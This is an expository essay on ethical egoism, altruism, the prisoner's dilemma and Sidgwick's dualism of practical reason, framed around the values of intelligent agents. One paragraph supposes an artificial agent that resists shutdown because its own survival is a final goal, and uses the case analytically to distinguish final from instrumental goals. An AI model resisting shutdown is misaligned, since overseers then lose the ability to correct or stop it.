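# Ethical egoism and altruism as foundations for the values of intelligent agents

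## What self-interest, selfishness and altruism mean

Ethical egoism is the moral theory that each agent ought to do what best serves its own interest, because it serves that interest. Most philosophers use "altruism" to mean acting to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Arguments over why people help one another go back at least to the second book of Plato's *Republic*, and the best-known modern defence of egoism is *The Virtue of Selfishness*, by the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. Designers of artificial agents now face a practical version of this debate, since an agent that acts on its own has to pursue something. Nearly every word in the debate has more than one meaning, and several familiar arguments depend on switching between meanings.

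### Three kinds of egoism

Robert Shaver's *Egoism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes three positions. Psychological egoism is the factual claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Ethical egoism is the moral claim that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what I have most reason to do, whatever morality requires. The "because" matters in both definitions, since an egoist thinks a benefit counts because I am the one who gets it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, can agree that I should see a dentist, but thinks the benefit counts because somebody gets it, whoever that is.

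Joshua May, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, retells a story about Abraham Lincoln that fits the psychological thesis and neither of the others. Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion took the rescue for a counter-example. Lincoln answered that he had done it for his own peace of mind. That is a view about why people act, with no view attached about how they ought to act, and a person could accept it and deplore it. John Stuart Mill may have held such a combination. John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, describe Mill as an egoist about motives and a utilitarian about morality, who therefore wanted social arrangements that would bring selfish people into line with utilitarian standards.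 (May notes that other readings of Mill are possible.)

The case of an undetectable lie shows how ethical and rational egoism differ. Suppose a witness would gain, on balance over her whole life, by telling a lie that nobody will ever discover. A rational egoist can admit that morality forbids the lie and still hold that she has most reason to tell it. An ethical egoist has to hold that the lie is morally right. A psychological egoist gives no advice and predicts only that the witness will ultimately be pursuing her own good, whether or not she lies.

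Psychological egoism is a claim about every human motive, so a single ultimate desire that isn't self-interested would refute it. The psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy and helping are strong evidence against it. Refuting it would not refute the two claims about what people ought to do, which need separate arguments.

### What counts as self-interest

To follow the advice "do what is best for yourself", a person needs a theory of what makes a life go well. Suppose a student is deciding whether to finish a hard mathematics degree. If self-interest is pleasure, as hedonists hold, she should compare how the years with and without the degree would feel. If it is the satisfaction of her desires, she should ask what she wants for herself, even if getting it will not be especially pleasant. On an objective theory, some things, such as knowledge or virtue, are good for her whether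 or not she wants them, so the mathematics she would learn is a reason to stay even if she has lost interest in it. Shaver also describes hybrid theories, on which knowledge that she enjoys or desires adds more to her life than the knowledge or the enjoyment would separately. Egoists who hold different theories could therefore disagree about whether she should finish the degree.

An objective theory can even make egoism look like ordinary morality. If being just and generous is part of living well, then a person who helps a friend for the friend's sake also benefits herself, which is roughly Aristotle's position. Shaver doubts that this helps egoism much. Someone's preferences might all favour ignoring the plight of others and rest on no mistake of fact. He may have a duty to help, but it seems implausible and paternalistic to insist that helping is good for him. On the other side, Richard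 Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, gives the example of a woman absorbed in philosophy who denies that she does it for her own good. Her friends may still reasonably think that it enriches her life.

Desire theories of self-interest need to restrict which desires count, because people want many things besides their own good. Without a restriction, egoism loses its content. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades and one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself may both be doing what they most want to do. If satisfying any desire counts as self-interest, the two men are equally self-interested, and the term no longer captures the difference people care about. Psychological egoism then becomes true by definition, because it claims only that people are motivated to do what they are motivated to do.

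Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, identified this mistake in his sermons, and later philosophers made the point more precise. Every desire I act on is mine, but it does not follow that every desire I act on is *for* something of mine. May cites Bernard Williams's distinction between desiring the satisfaction of one's desire, which means only that the desired thing comes about, and desiring one's own satisfaction, which means pleasure or contentment. The soldier who throws himself on a grenade satisfies his desire to save others but does not live to feel pleasure or contentment.

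Normative theories of egoism also lose their distinctive content if self-interest includes every desire. Rational egoism then becomes the instrumental theory of rationality, which holds that one ought to do whatever best satisfies one's preferences. Someone who most prefers to give everything away would follow egoism perfectly by doing so. Defenders of egoism therefore usually limit self-interest to self-regarding desires. A desire for my own pleasure is clearly self-regarding, while a desire that a stranger recover from an illness clearly is not, but the boundary is vague. Doris and colleagues mention the desire that *I* be the one to relieve my friend's suffering, which seems only partly self-regarding.

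In ordinary use, selfishness means pursuing one's own interest with too little regard for others. May gives the example of wanting a well-deserved nap that inconveniences no one, which is self-interested but which nobody would call selfish. Rand used "selfishness" to mean rational concern with one's own interest, without the accusation the word usually carries, so praising selfishness in her sense is not praising what most people mean by it.

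### Four senses of altruism

An altruistic motive can be mixed with self-interest and need not involve sacrifice. Kraut describes a driver who slows down near playing children because she does not want to hurt them. She may also want to avoid the penalty for reckless driving, and she may be in no hurry anyway, but her caution is still altruistic because concern for the children is one of her reasons. Even pure altruism does not require a loss. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket phones the box office so that somebody else can have the seat, at no gain or loss to himself. Kraut calls an act altruistic in the "weak" sense if the benefit to another is at least part of the motive, and reserves "strong" altruism for acts that the agent expects to cost her something. Most people would think a person insufficiently altruistic if he acted altruistically in the weak sense every day but never accepted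 a loss. Moral acts are not always altruistic. Returning a borrowed book because one promised to is a moral act that is not motivated by particular concern for the owner's welfare, whereas giving someone a book because she will enjoy it is altruistic.

The word "altruism" began with a much more demanding doctrine. The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined it in 1851 from the Italian *altrui*, "of others", as Suzanne Keen recounts in an essay on The Victorian Web, and it reached English the following year. Comte was then turning his philosophy, positivism, into a religion with Humanity in place of God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*, he counted ten basic emotional drives in human beings, seven egoistic and three altruistic. He thought the altruistic drives were innate but weak, and that the great human problem was to make them prevail over the egoistic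 ones, so that people learn to live for others. Comte's *Catechism of Positive Religion* of 1852 set his "altruistic" system of belief against its "egoistic" rivals.

How much self-denial Comte intended is debatable. A University of Sydney commentary takes the motto "live for others" literally, to mean that one should do only what benefits others, which goes well beyond loving one's neighbour as oneself. Yet Keen quotes a passage in which Comte appeals partly to the reader's own good. It recommends living for others as the only way to develop one's whole existence freely, because other people assist our sympathetic impulses and obstruct our self-regarding ones. Rand's followers nonetheless attack the literal reading. The Atlas Society's *Altruism* (2010), a short reply to a reader from an organisation that promotes Rand's philosophy, explains that the movement uses the word in Comte's sense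 of sacrifice to society, and concedes that many people mean something closer to basic decency or generosity. An argument against the doctrine of self-sacrifice may therefore not apply to the driver and the man with the ticket.

Altruism in the biological sense requires no motive. An organism behaves altruistically if and only if its behaviour lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will have, while raising the fitness of another. Even a creature without a mind can meet this definition. A mother who wants her child to flourish purely for the child's sake will usually not meet it, since helping her offspring tends to increase her own fitness. Doris and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, conclude that motives and evolutionary altruism cannot simply be inferred from each other.

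Finally, people sometimes call an agent altruistic when they mean that it is impartial, giving everyone's interests, including its own, equal weight. Impartiality differs from self-sacrifice. Suppose a single dose of a painkiller would spare me ten units of pain or spare you three. An egoist in my place would take it, and so would an impartial agent, because the larger benefit is mine. Someone who lives only for others would give it to you. If the numbers were reversed, the impartial agent would give you the dose, while the egoist would still keep it.

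### Between egoism and self-sacrifice

Few moral theories force a person to choose between living for herself and living for others, though writers on both sides sometimes argue as if she must. Even consequentialists, who ask each person to bring about the greatest balance of good over bad and to give her own good no extra weight, can allow her to pay some special attention to herself, because she knows when she is hungry without asking, and feeding herself usually takes less effort than finding out what a stranger needs. Kraut points out that this may still leave her little room for her own life, since she is only one person and there are very many others she could help.

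Kraut describes a weaker kind of impartiality, which requires only that the same rules apply to everyone. Suppose a lifeguard can swim north to a small group that includes a friend, or south to a larger group of strangers. For a consequentialist, the friendship by itself adds nothing to the value of going north. Under the weaker requirement, the lifeguard may count the friendship as long as any other lifeguard in the same position may do the same. Common-sense morality seems to work this way. People must help strangers in need unless the burden is too heavy, and each adult has a special responsibility for her own life. People may also give more than the rules require.

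One can therefore consistently reject both egoism and Comte's doctrine. The difficulty for this middle position is explaining how much weight one's own interests should get and why.

### Final and instrumental goals

Whether an agent pursues a good for its own sake matters as much as whose good it pursues. An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only as a means to something else. In an example from Doris and colleagues, a person wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so forms an instrumental desire to go to Main Street. Some desires must be final, because otherwise chains of instrumental desires would run in a circle or go on forever.

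An artificial agent might have only one final goal, to copy a library's records onto new servers by Friday. If it learns that its machine will lose power on Wednesday, it might move itself to another. An agent that also had its own survival as a final goal might behave identically, so an observer could mistake one for the other. The observer could tell them apart by offering to have another program finish the copying sooner and with fewer errors if the agent shuts down now. An agent that protects itself only to finish the task will accept, while one that has its own survival as a final goal will resist.

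The copying agent also shows that a goal can be free of self-interest without being benevolent. Its final goal concerns only the state of some servers, not anyone's welfare. People can have such goals too. May borrows Williams's example of a "madman" who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. He might provide for it in his will, with no thought of enjoying the spectacle. If people have ultimate desires like this, psychological egoism is false, but it doesn't follow that anyone is an altruist.

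The history of a goal also doesn't settle what kind of goal it is. A child may first help others because helping brings praise, and later come to want to help for its own sake. On Shaver's view, the later desire is for the good of others, whatever produced it. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work Doris and colleagues discuss, are more cautious. If an organism has learned through reward to desire another's good, they count that desire as altruistic, but only in a "non-classical" way, because the organism has it as a result of having benefited itself.

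### The prisoner's dilemma

Self-interested agents can get in one another's way even when both reason faultlessly. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and each cares much more about personal freedom than about the other's welfare. A prosecutor offers each of them release in return for a confession that convicts the other. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both keep silent, the prosecutor has a much weaker case. Keeping silent is "cooperating" (with the accomplice) and confessing is "defecting". The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual points, with the first player's score first in each cell:

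| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players meet once, and each wants only to get as many points as possible for itself. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

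A change of motive changes the result. Let an agent value each point that goes to the other player at *w* times a point of its own, so that *w* is 0 for an egoist and 1 for an impartial agent. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better when *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so cooperation is better when *w* is above one quarter. Two impartial agents will thus cooperate, and with the same table of points in front of them they no longer face a dilemma. An agent with *w* at one half does something odder: it does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. A moderate concern for others does not guarantee cooperation. (These sums treat the points as amounts of welfare on a common scale. The argument for defection needs only their order.)

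An egoist may help others as a means to its own ends, and an altruist may look after itself so that it can keep helping, so the choice between them is a choice of final goals. Should an intelligent agent's basic motive be concern for its own interests, concern for the interests of others, or some mixture of the two?

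## Ethical egoism and the arguments for it

According to ethical egoism, I morally ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it serves my interests better than any alternative. The "if" means that I do wrong when I pass up the act that is best for me. The "only if" means that I never have a duty to sacrifice my own interests. The "because" means that the benefit to me is what makes an act my duty. Stuart Rachels (2002) points out in *Nagelian arguments against egoism* that, on this view, if you were torturing me, my pain would not in itself give you any reason to stop. You may well have a reason, such as the risk of prison, but my pain gives you one only if it somehow affects you.

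Some versions of ethical egoism are less strict. Alexander Moseley, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a weak egoism which holds that promoting one's own good is always moral, but that not promoting it may sometimes be moral too. An egoist could also require only a satisfactory level of one's own welfare, or judge rules and character traits instead of single acts. The arguments for and against these variants are largely the same.

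### Robbery, promises and friends

Nathan Nobis, in *Ethical Egoism*, imagines that you cannot pay all of the credit card bill due tonight, and that you know of an elderly person who always carries a lot of cash on an evening walk. Suppose the cash would increase your well-being by 10 units and an arrest would reduce it by 200. If the police are certain to catch you, robbing this person leaves you 190 units worse off, so egoism forbids it. If the chance of arrest is 60 per cent, you can expect to lose 110 units. At 5 per cent, the expected penalty equals the gain, and below that you can expect to benefit. If nobody could ever find out, you gain 10 units, and egoism requires the robbery unless something else would benefit you more.

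Guilt also affects the calculation. Nobis's egoist would say that you shouldn't feel guilty, because you have done nothing wrong. But Henry Sidgwick observed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people who change their moral theory keep some of the likes and aversions of their upbringing. Under egoism, a convert who would suffer 15 units of remorse should therefore leave the pensioner alone, while his callous neighbour, who would suffer none, should go ahead.

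For an egoist, the main risk in breaking a promise is usually a loss of trust. Suppose I have promised to lend a neighbour my van on Saturday but would now rather use it myself. If she is certain or likely to learn that my excuse is false, I should normally keep my promise, because her future help is worth more to me than using the van that day. If she can never find out, I should break it. I may also have reason to break it when she is certain to find out. For example, she may be emigrating on Sunday and have nobody left here to tell, so her anger would do me little harm.

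Helping a friend is often a pleasure in itself, which gives an egoist a reason to do it. She should also visit a friend in hospital if the friend would notice her absence and resent it. If the friend is unconscious and nobody will ever know whether she came, the visit has to benefit her in some other way, perhaps by easing her own worry. She doesn't have to think about these benefits during the visit. Sidgwick thought that people serve their own interests best when they limit how much they consciously pursue them and leave room for disinterested impulses, so an egoist has good reason to let herself grow fond of people. But he didn't think affection could permanently replace self-interest as her guide, because a sane person who still believed in egoism would reconsider if affection demanded an extreme sacrifice.

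In a stable society, decent behaviour usually serves the egoist's own interests. Sidgwick's rational egoist keeps his promises, tells the truth, works hard, controls his temper and readily does any kindness that requires little sacrifice compared with the pleasure it gives. A utilitarian might live much the same way, but would deny that rescuing a drowning child is a duty only because the rescuer benefits.

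### Looking after oneself for everyone's benefit

A popular defence of egoism starts from the observation that people know their own wants better than anyone else does.

1. Everyone does best when each person looks after her own interests, because people who meddle in other lives tend to do it badly.
2. People ought to act in whatever way is best for everyone.
3. So each person ought to look after her own interests.

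An egoist cannot accept the second premise, because it makes the general good the standard and recommends self-interest only when it serves that good. Moseley calls this position conditional egoism. His example is Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest, but also accepted that self-interested behaviour ought to be stopped where it harms society. Herbert Spencer argued that people who neglect themselves will die and leave nobody to care for others. He too appealed to a wider good, since he called self-preservation a requisite of universal welfare.

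The first premise is also doubtful. Nobis questions whether feeding starving people is meddling. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each look after themselves get 1 point apiece, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose the egoist drops the appeal to everyone's good and says that *I* should favour universal egoism because I would gain from it. I would gain more if I looked after myself and other people looked after me as well. (Rand's defence of egoism takes a different route, through the value of each person's own life.)

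### Self-interest as the only source of reasons

Another argument concerns the authority of morality. A person who asks why she should do her duty seems entitled to a reason.

1. If morality requires an act of me, I have most reason to do it.
2. I have most reason to do an act only if it is best for me.
3. So morality can require an act of me only if it is best for me.

The philosopher Kurt Baier calls the idea behind the first premise "ethical rationalism", according to course material from Achieving the Dream, an American education charity. The second premise is only half of rational egoism, and the conclusion is only half of ethical egoism, because it rules out duties that do not serve the agent's interests but does not make every act that serves them a duty. A defender can reach full ethical egoism with a stronger first premise, that the best moral theory must identify what I have most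 reason to do. Shaver finds this premise plausible in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

The argument then depends on rational egoism, which needs its own defence. One defence is that a reason must be capable of moving the person who has it, and that only self-interest moves anyone. But this assumes psychological egoism, and Batson's experiments are strong evidence against it. Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is easier to believe. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. But if people sometimes make uncompensated sacrifices, a duty to make one does not require the impossible.

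Even if psychological egoism were true, it would create a problem for ethical egoists. Suppose a job abroad would be the best thing for me, but I am convinced it would ruin my life. If psychological egoism is true, I cannot aim at taking the job, yet ethical egoism still implies that I ought to take it.

A rational egoist might appeal instead to our confident judgements about what it makes sense to do, but the instrumental theory, which tells people to satisfy whatever preferences they have, seems to fit these judgements better. A mother who wants her son to survive more than she wants anything else may act rationally in dying to save him. Rational egoists have to call her irrational unless dying is better for her than living on without him.

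Rational egoism needs a defence because a more modest theory is available. Derek Parfit compared it with a "present-aim" theory, on which a person's reasons depend only on what she wants now. On that theory, someone who cares nothing today about her old age has no reason to pay into a pension. On rational egoism, she should pay if she will be better off over her whole life, so the theory already requires people to give up what they want now for something they don't yet care about.

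### Egoism as an explanation of common duties

Egoists can also defend their theory as a scientist would, by showing that it fits the evidence. In ethics, the evidence is usually our most confident moral judgements.

1. The best moral theory is the one that best explains those judgements.
2. Egoism explains them best, because honesty, promise-keeping and restraint bring each person trust, help and safety.
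3. So egoism is the best moral theory.

The explanation has merits. People will stop accepting promises from someone who breaks them whenever it suits her. Egoism even does better than utilitarianism in some cases, because it allows me to keep a job that would benefit somebody else slightly more and does not require me to let others exploit me.

Ethical egoism has trouble accounting for duties that don't benefit the person who has them. If I can save a drowning stranger and only get my sleeve wet, almost everyone thinks I must, even if the stranger can never return the favor and nobody is watching. Sidgwick noticed that the rewards of good conduct depend on the power of the people who receive it. Self-interest gives us reason to be useful chiefly to the rich and powerful and to avoid injuring those who can retaliate, whereas morality protects the poor and feeble too. Egoism can also rank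 duties strangely. In Shaver's example, I might benefit more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief, and an egoist would then have to rank the opera hall first.

Sidgwick doubted that the pleasures of virtue and the pains of remorse are strong enough to make duty always serve self-interest. He considered a soldier whose duty is to face certain and painful death, and who could avoid it with little or no loss of reputation. Doing his duty would be in the soldier's interest only if remorse would otherwise make the rest of his life worthless. Sidgwick thought this an extravagant assumption, since most people feel other pleasures and pains far more keenly than those of conscience.

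An egoist might also argue that people gain the benefits of cooperation only if they really give weight to others, so by egoism's own standard they should adopt another morality. David Gauthier's derivation of cooperation from self-interest is the best-known attempt of this kind. Shaver objects that acting for long enough as if others mattered will usually earn the same trust, and that people who do convert may one day have to make a sacrifice that brings them no benefit in return. Sidgwick thinks that duty and self-interest generally agree, but that they would agree completely only if people's moral feelings were far stronger than they are, or in a Utopia where the law caught every offender.

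### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick thought egoism was as rational as impartial benevolence, even though the two conflict, and he never resolved this contradiction.

Sidgwick arrived there by looking for self-evident moral principles. He thought "I ought to speak the truth" and "I ought to keep my promises" needed further justification, but he considered three more abstract principles self-evident. Justice forbids A to treat B in a way that it would be wrong for B to treat A, if the only difference between the cases is that A and B are different people. Prudence requires me to care equally about all parts of my life, so that I do not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later (allowing for uncertainty). Benevolence extends the same reasoning across lives. Just as my good as a whole is made up of goods at different times, universal good is made up of the goods of different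 individuals, none of whom matters more than another from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. I should therefore regard another person's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller or I am less able to know or achieve it.

An egoist can accept the principle of justice by agreeing that other people should also choose their own happiness over the general happiness. He can also resist John Stuart Mill's argument for utilitarianism. Mill reasoned that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all people together. Sidgwick objected that if each person wants only his own portion of happiness, nobody wants the total. The principle of benevolence would supply the missing step, but to reach it from his own starting point, the egoist would have to grant that his happiness is part of universal good. He can instead claim only that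 his happiness is the ultimate end for him.

Sidgwick thought this refusal reasonable. Common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental". I am concerned with the quality of my own existence in a way that I am not concerned with anyone else's, and he did not see how anybody could prove that this difference has no bearing on what I should ultimately aim at. In notes that appeared after his death, Sidgwick recalled that he could no more deny that it is rational to put oneself first than that it is rational to sacrifice oneself. He found support in Butler, who had named reasonable self-love and conscience as the two chief principles of human nature, and he called the result the dualism of practical reason. It consists of three claims:

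- Reason requires me to do what is best for my own happiness on the whole.
- Reason requires me to do what is best for the general happiness.
- Sometimes no single act is best for both.

Since Sidgwick would not give up either requirement, he could escape the contradiction only by showing that they never conflict. Experience suggested that they do, because in some cases law, reputation and conscience all fail to make duty serve a person's own interest. Utilitarians could try to change this with better laws and moral education, but Sidgwick pointed out that this does not settle what an egoist should do in the meantime. A God who adequately rewarded duty and punished its violation would settle it, as would any other moral order in the universe with the same effect, because nobody could then lose by serving the general happiness.

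Sidgwick could find no intuition that such an order exists. He wished that it did, but a large proportion of human desires go unfulfilled. He left open whether we might accept it anyway because practical reason cannot be consistent without it. If we believe some general truths about nature only because we are strongly disposed to and cannot organise our knowledge without them, he thought it would be hard to reject a similar assumption in ethics.

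*The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* quotes the bleak ending of the book's first edition, which says that without a solution "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". Sidgwick reportedly told a friend that the book's first word was "Ethics" and its last "failure", a remark Anthony Skelton repeats in *On Henry Sidgwick's "My Station and Its Duties"*. In the calmer final version, Sidgwick says that we need not abandon morality, which sympathy, upbringing and self-interest would continue to support in ordinary cases. But where duty and interest plainly conflict, reason would not move us either way, and we would act on the stronger of our non-rational impulses.

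Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason only partly supports ethical egoism. The egoists' argument from reasons requires self-interest to be the only source of reasons, but Sidgwick held that the general good was an equally authoritative source. Even if the universe rewarded virtue, so that egoists and utilitarians agreed about what to do, they would still disagree about whether the reward is what makes an act right.

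Critics have questioned Sidgwick's egoistic principle. Shaver notes that utilitarians accept the facts that separate people, such as their different histories and memories, and that these facts do not show whose good I should pursue. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to decide between egoism and utilitarianism with an evolutionary argument, which Peter Andes (2019) discusses in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*. They argue that believing in rational egoism would help people to leave descendants whether or not it was true, but believing in utilitarianism would not, so the intuitive appeal of egoism is poor evidence for it. Shaver replies that natural selection is more likely to favour devotion to one's relatives, which can require a parent to die for her family even when egoism forbids it. And if evolution had disposed us to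 believe in rational egoism, we would expect many people to believe in it, but very few do.

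## The standard objections to ethical egoism and the replies

A theory can be true even if nobody has found a good argument for it, so the weakness of the arguments for ethical egoism does not refute it. Many critics have therefore attacked the theory directly, and the most ambitious have tried to show that it contradicts itself.

### Inconsistency

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), traced the trouble to the phrase "my own good". A pleasure can be mine, because I am the one who feels it. But Moore held that its goodness cannot be mine, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. When I call something my own good, all I can mean is that it is good, without qualification, that I should have it. He concluded that egoism is contradictory:

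1. If a person's own happiness is the only thing he ought ultimately to aim at, it must be the only good thing there is.
2. According to egoism, each person's own happiness is the only thing he ought ultimately to aim at.
3. So many different things are each the only good thing there is.

Moore added that even if God ensured that virtue always served a person's own happiness, which might have solved Sidgwick's problem, it would still be contradictory to call each person's happiness the sole good.

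Egoists can reject the first premise. C. D. Broad, whom Shaver quotes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, pointed out that an egoist may think equally pleasant experiences equally good, whoever has them, and still hold that each person is properly concerned only with his own. Someone who refuses to break a promise, even to stop two other people from breaking theirs, also denies that people must always produce as much good as possible. An egoist can also speak of what is good *for* someone without implying that everyone should bring it about, as a doctor does in saying that rest would be good for Anna.

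Brian Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism" (1957) looked for an inconsistency in the egoist's attitudes. Medlin thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes rather than state facts, and that people assert them largely to influence one another. Bruce Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (2013) applies this view to a universal egoist called Brian. Brian wants Tom to come out on top and doesn't care about Dick, but he also wants Dick to come out on top and doesn't care about Tom, and so on for everyone else. Medlin argued that such incompatible desires cannot serve as an ultimate principle because they leave people not knowing what to do. John Hospers replied in 1961 that Brian need only hope that each of them *tries* to come out on top, just as a neutral spectator at a tennis match can want both players to do their best.

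Kurt Baier's *The Moral Point of View* (1958) gives an example in which B and K are both running for president. Only one can win, and each would gain if the other were dead.

1. If egoism is true, B ought to kill K, and K ought to stop him.
2. It is wrong to stop someone from doing what he ought to do.
3. So if egoism is true, K's self-defence is both wrong and not wrong, which is impossible.

Jesse Kalin answered this kind of argument in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) by comparing egoists to chess players. I may see that my opponent ought to move her bishop and put my king in check, but I don't have to want her to do it or help her. Each player's "ought" concerns what will win the game for that player. If moral "oughts" are relative to agents in the same way, the fact that B has most reason to kill K gives K no reason to let him, and the second premise is false.

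Richmond Campbell tried in 1972 to do without that premise. He thought it self-evident that if two agents each ought to do something in the same situation, it must be logically possible for both to do it. B cannot kill K while K prevents him, so egoism would still be false. John Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, replies with a case that doesn't depend on egoism. If Mel climbs a mountain, his mother will give two million dollars to good charities. If Nell stops him by taking climbing gear from his backpack, his father will give thirty million. Nell isn't going to try, and Mel knows it, so the best thing he can do is climb. The best thing Nell can do is stop him. Utilitarians, among others, should say that Mel ought to climb and that Nell ought to stop him, so Campbell's argument would refute utilitarianism as well as egoism. The case is also a counter-example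 to Baier's second premise.

The chess comparison defends egoism against the charge of inconsistency but makes it awkward to teach, since chess players don't tell their opponents the best move. Medlin asked why an egoist would urge other people to pursue their own advantage when they will then damage his. In Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*, Jill can admit that it would be rational for Jack to serve his own interests at her expense, but only to someone who promises not to tell Jack. An egoist might still publish a book on egoism if the royalties outweighed the harm her converts would do her. Medlin thought that a doctrine one can preach only in special circumstances was becoming a mere resolve to look after oneself, which is not a moral position.

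Shaver adds that an egoist is unlikely to blame other people for failing to be egoists, or to justify her conduct to them on egoistic grounds. If a moral theory must be one that people can openly share, ethical egoism may not qualify. An egoist could then stop calling the theory moral and defend rational egoism instead. Kalin's definition is already close to this, since it concerns what a person ought to do all things considered. Tilley thinks philosophers have long agreed that every attempt to show that egoism is inconsistent has failed. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, James Rachels, one of egoism's best-known critics, conceded that it cannot be logically refuted.

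### Arbitrariness

James Rachels preferred to compare egoism with racism.

1. I may treat one person better than another only if some relevant difference between them justifies it.
2. Egoism requires me to put my interests before everyone else's, although no relevant difference between us justifies it.
3. So egoism is unacceptable, for the same reason that racism is.

Stephen Leach (2023), in *The Best Criticism of Ethical Egoism*, thinks this is probably the strongest objection, because it does not assume an impersonal standpoint from which to judge between rivals. An egoist may protest that he doesn't consider himself superior to anyone, since his theory allows everyone to favour themselves. But a racist could also favour his own race merely because it is his own and invite everyone else to do the same, and we would still want to know why race should matter.

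Perhaps preferences can justify the distinction between oneself and others. If I like anchovies and hate broccoli, I am not being arbitrary when I buy anchovies. Shaver replies that liking blue-eyed people is not a good enough reason to care only about their welfare. Some people may not prefer their own welfare, and this defence would give them no reason to pursue it.

A better reply is that explanations have to stop somewhere. If I say I took an aspirin to feel better, nobody asks why that matters. This shows that my welfare can give me a reason without further justification. But "she was freezing" seems just as complete an explanation of why I gave a stranger my coat, and an egoist has to reject it unless I somehow benefited.

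Sidgwick's remark that the distinction between individuals is "real and fundamental" supports the egoist only if the distinction also matters to what we should do. Sidgwick thought that the individual's point of view and the point of view of the universe were both reasonable starting places, while those of a family or a country were arbitrary. Shaver finds it hard to see why. Each of us is an individual but also a member of a family, and if the universal point of view is better because it draws no distinctions, the individual's is as suspect as the family's.

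Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) argues against egoism by analogy with prudence. I have a reason today to prevent a toothache next month, because next month will be as real as today. Someone who saw no reason to prevent it would fail to treat the present as one time among many. Nagel thinks that a person who sees no reason to relieve other people's pain similarly fails to treat himself as one person among many. If a stranger is standing on my foot, I want him to move, and I also think he has a reason to. That reason should remain if I describe the scene impersonally, as one man standing on another man's foot, without saying which man is me.

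Egoists can answer that an outside observer sees only that the man in pain has a reason to pull his foot free. To show more than this, Nagel needs the claim that pain is bad because of how it feels, not because of whose it is. Stuart Rachels, James Rachels's son, examines a version of this claim on which my pain seems bad when I reflect on it, even if I don't think about its relation to me. He calls egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". Nagel later gave up the view that every reason must be a reason for everyone. For example, my wish to climb Kilimanjaro may give me a reason to climb it without giving you any reason to help. But he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason, and one such reason would be enough to make egoism false.

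### Wrong verdicts and wrong reasons

Egoism can require plainly wrong acts other than the undetectable robbery. One of James Rachels's examples is a real pharmacist who made money by diluting the drugs he sold to cancer patients and was sent to prison. Egoism would require another pharmacist to dilute drugs for profit if he were certain never to be caught, would feel no remorse, and had no better way of using his time.

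1. If egoism is true, this pharmacist ought to dilute the drugs.
2. He ought not to dilute them.
3. So egoism is false.

Replying that such crimes are usually imprudent doesn't help the egoist, because the example stipulates that this one isn't. She can only accept the first premise and deny the second. She might say that our horror comes from the conventional morality she is asking us to give up. But then she can no longer defend egoism as the best explanation of our confident moral judgements, since few are more confident than this one.

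Egoism can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a woman pulls a child out of a canal because she expects a reward from the child's rich parents. Egoists and their critics agree that she ought to have done it. H. A. Prichard objected that the benefit to the rescuer isn't what *makes* the rescue her duty. He was not objecting to selfish motives. An egoist might well advise the woman to become fond of children, but would still think the rescue was right only because it was best for her.

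Shaver finds this convincing about moral duty but less so about what a person has most reason to do, since many philosophers of the past took self-interest very seriously as a guide to action. (That changed fast. Shaver's *The Decline of Egoism* (2022) quotes W. D. Ross, Prichard's colleague at Oxford, on a generation that already considered the pursuit of one's own pleasure alone "out of date".) A. C. Ewing's form of the objection applies to rational egoism too:

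1. If egoism is true, the fact that a child will otherwise drown is not in itself any reason to save her.
2. That fact is a reason to save her.
3. So egoism is false.

The second premise is modest, since it can be true however strong the reason is, and even if self-interest also provides reasons. Egoists may object that it begs the question, because it is what they deny, and that people who disagree about it should suspend judgement.

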